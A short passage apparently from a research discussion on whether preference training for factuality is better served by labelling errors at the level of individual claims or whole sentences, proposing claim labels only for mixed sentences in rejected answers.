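The case for claim labels is stronger in rejected answers. Penalizing a whole mixed sentence makes its true claims less likely too, while dropping the sentence leaves most errors unpenalized when errors occur independently. A compromise would be to label chosen answers by sentence and split only the mixed sentences in rejected answers into claims. In the example with three claims, this would penalize all the false claims and none of the true ones, and only about half of the rejected sentences would need claim labels.

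No experiment seems to have compared claim masks and sentence masks in a preference loss on the same pairs. FARCA's comparison is the closest, and its difference of about one point suggests the benefit may be modest, at least for small models.
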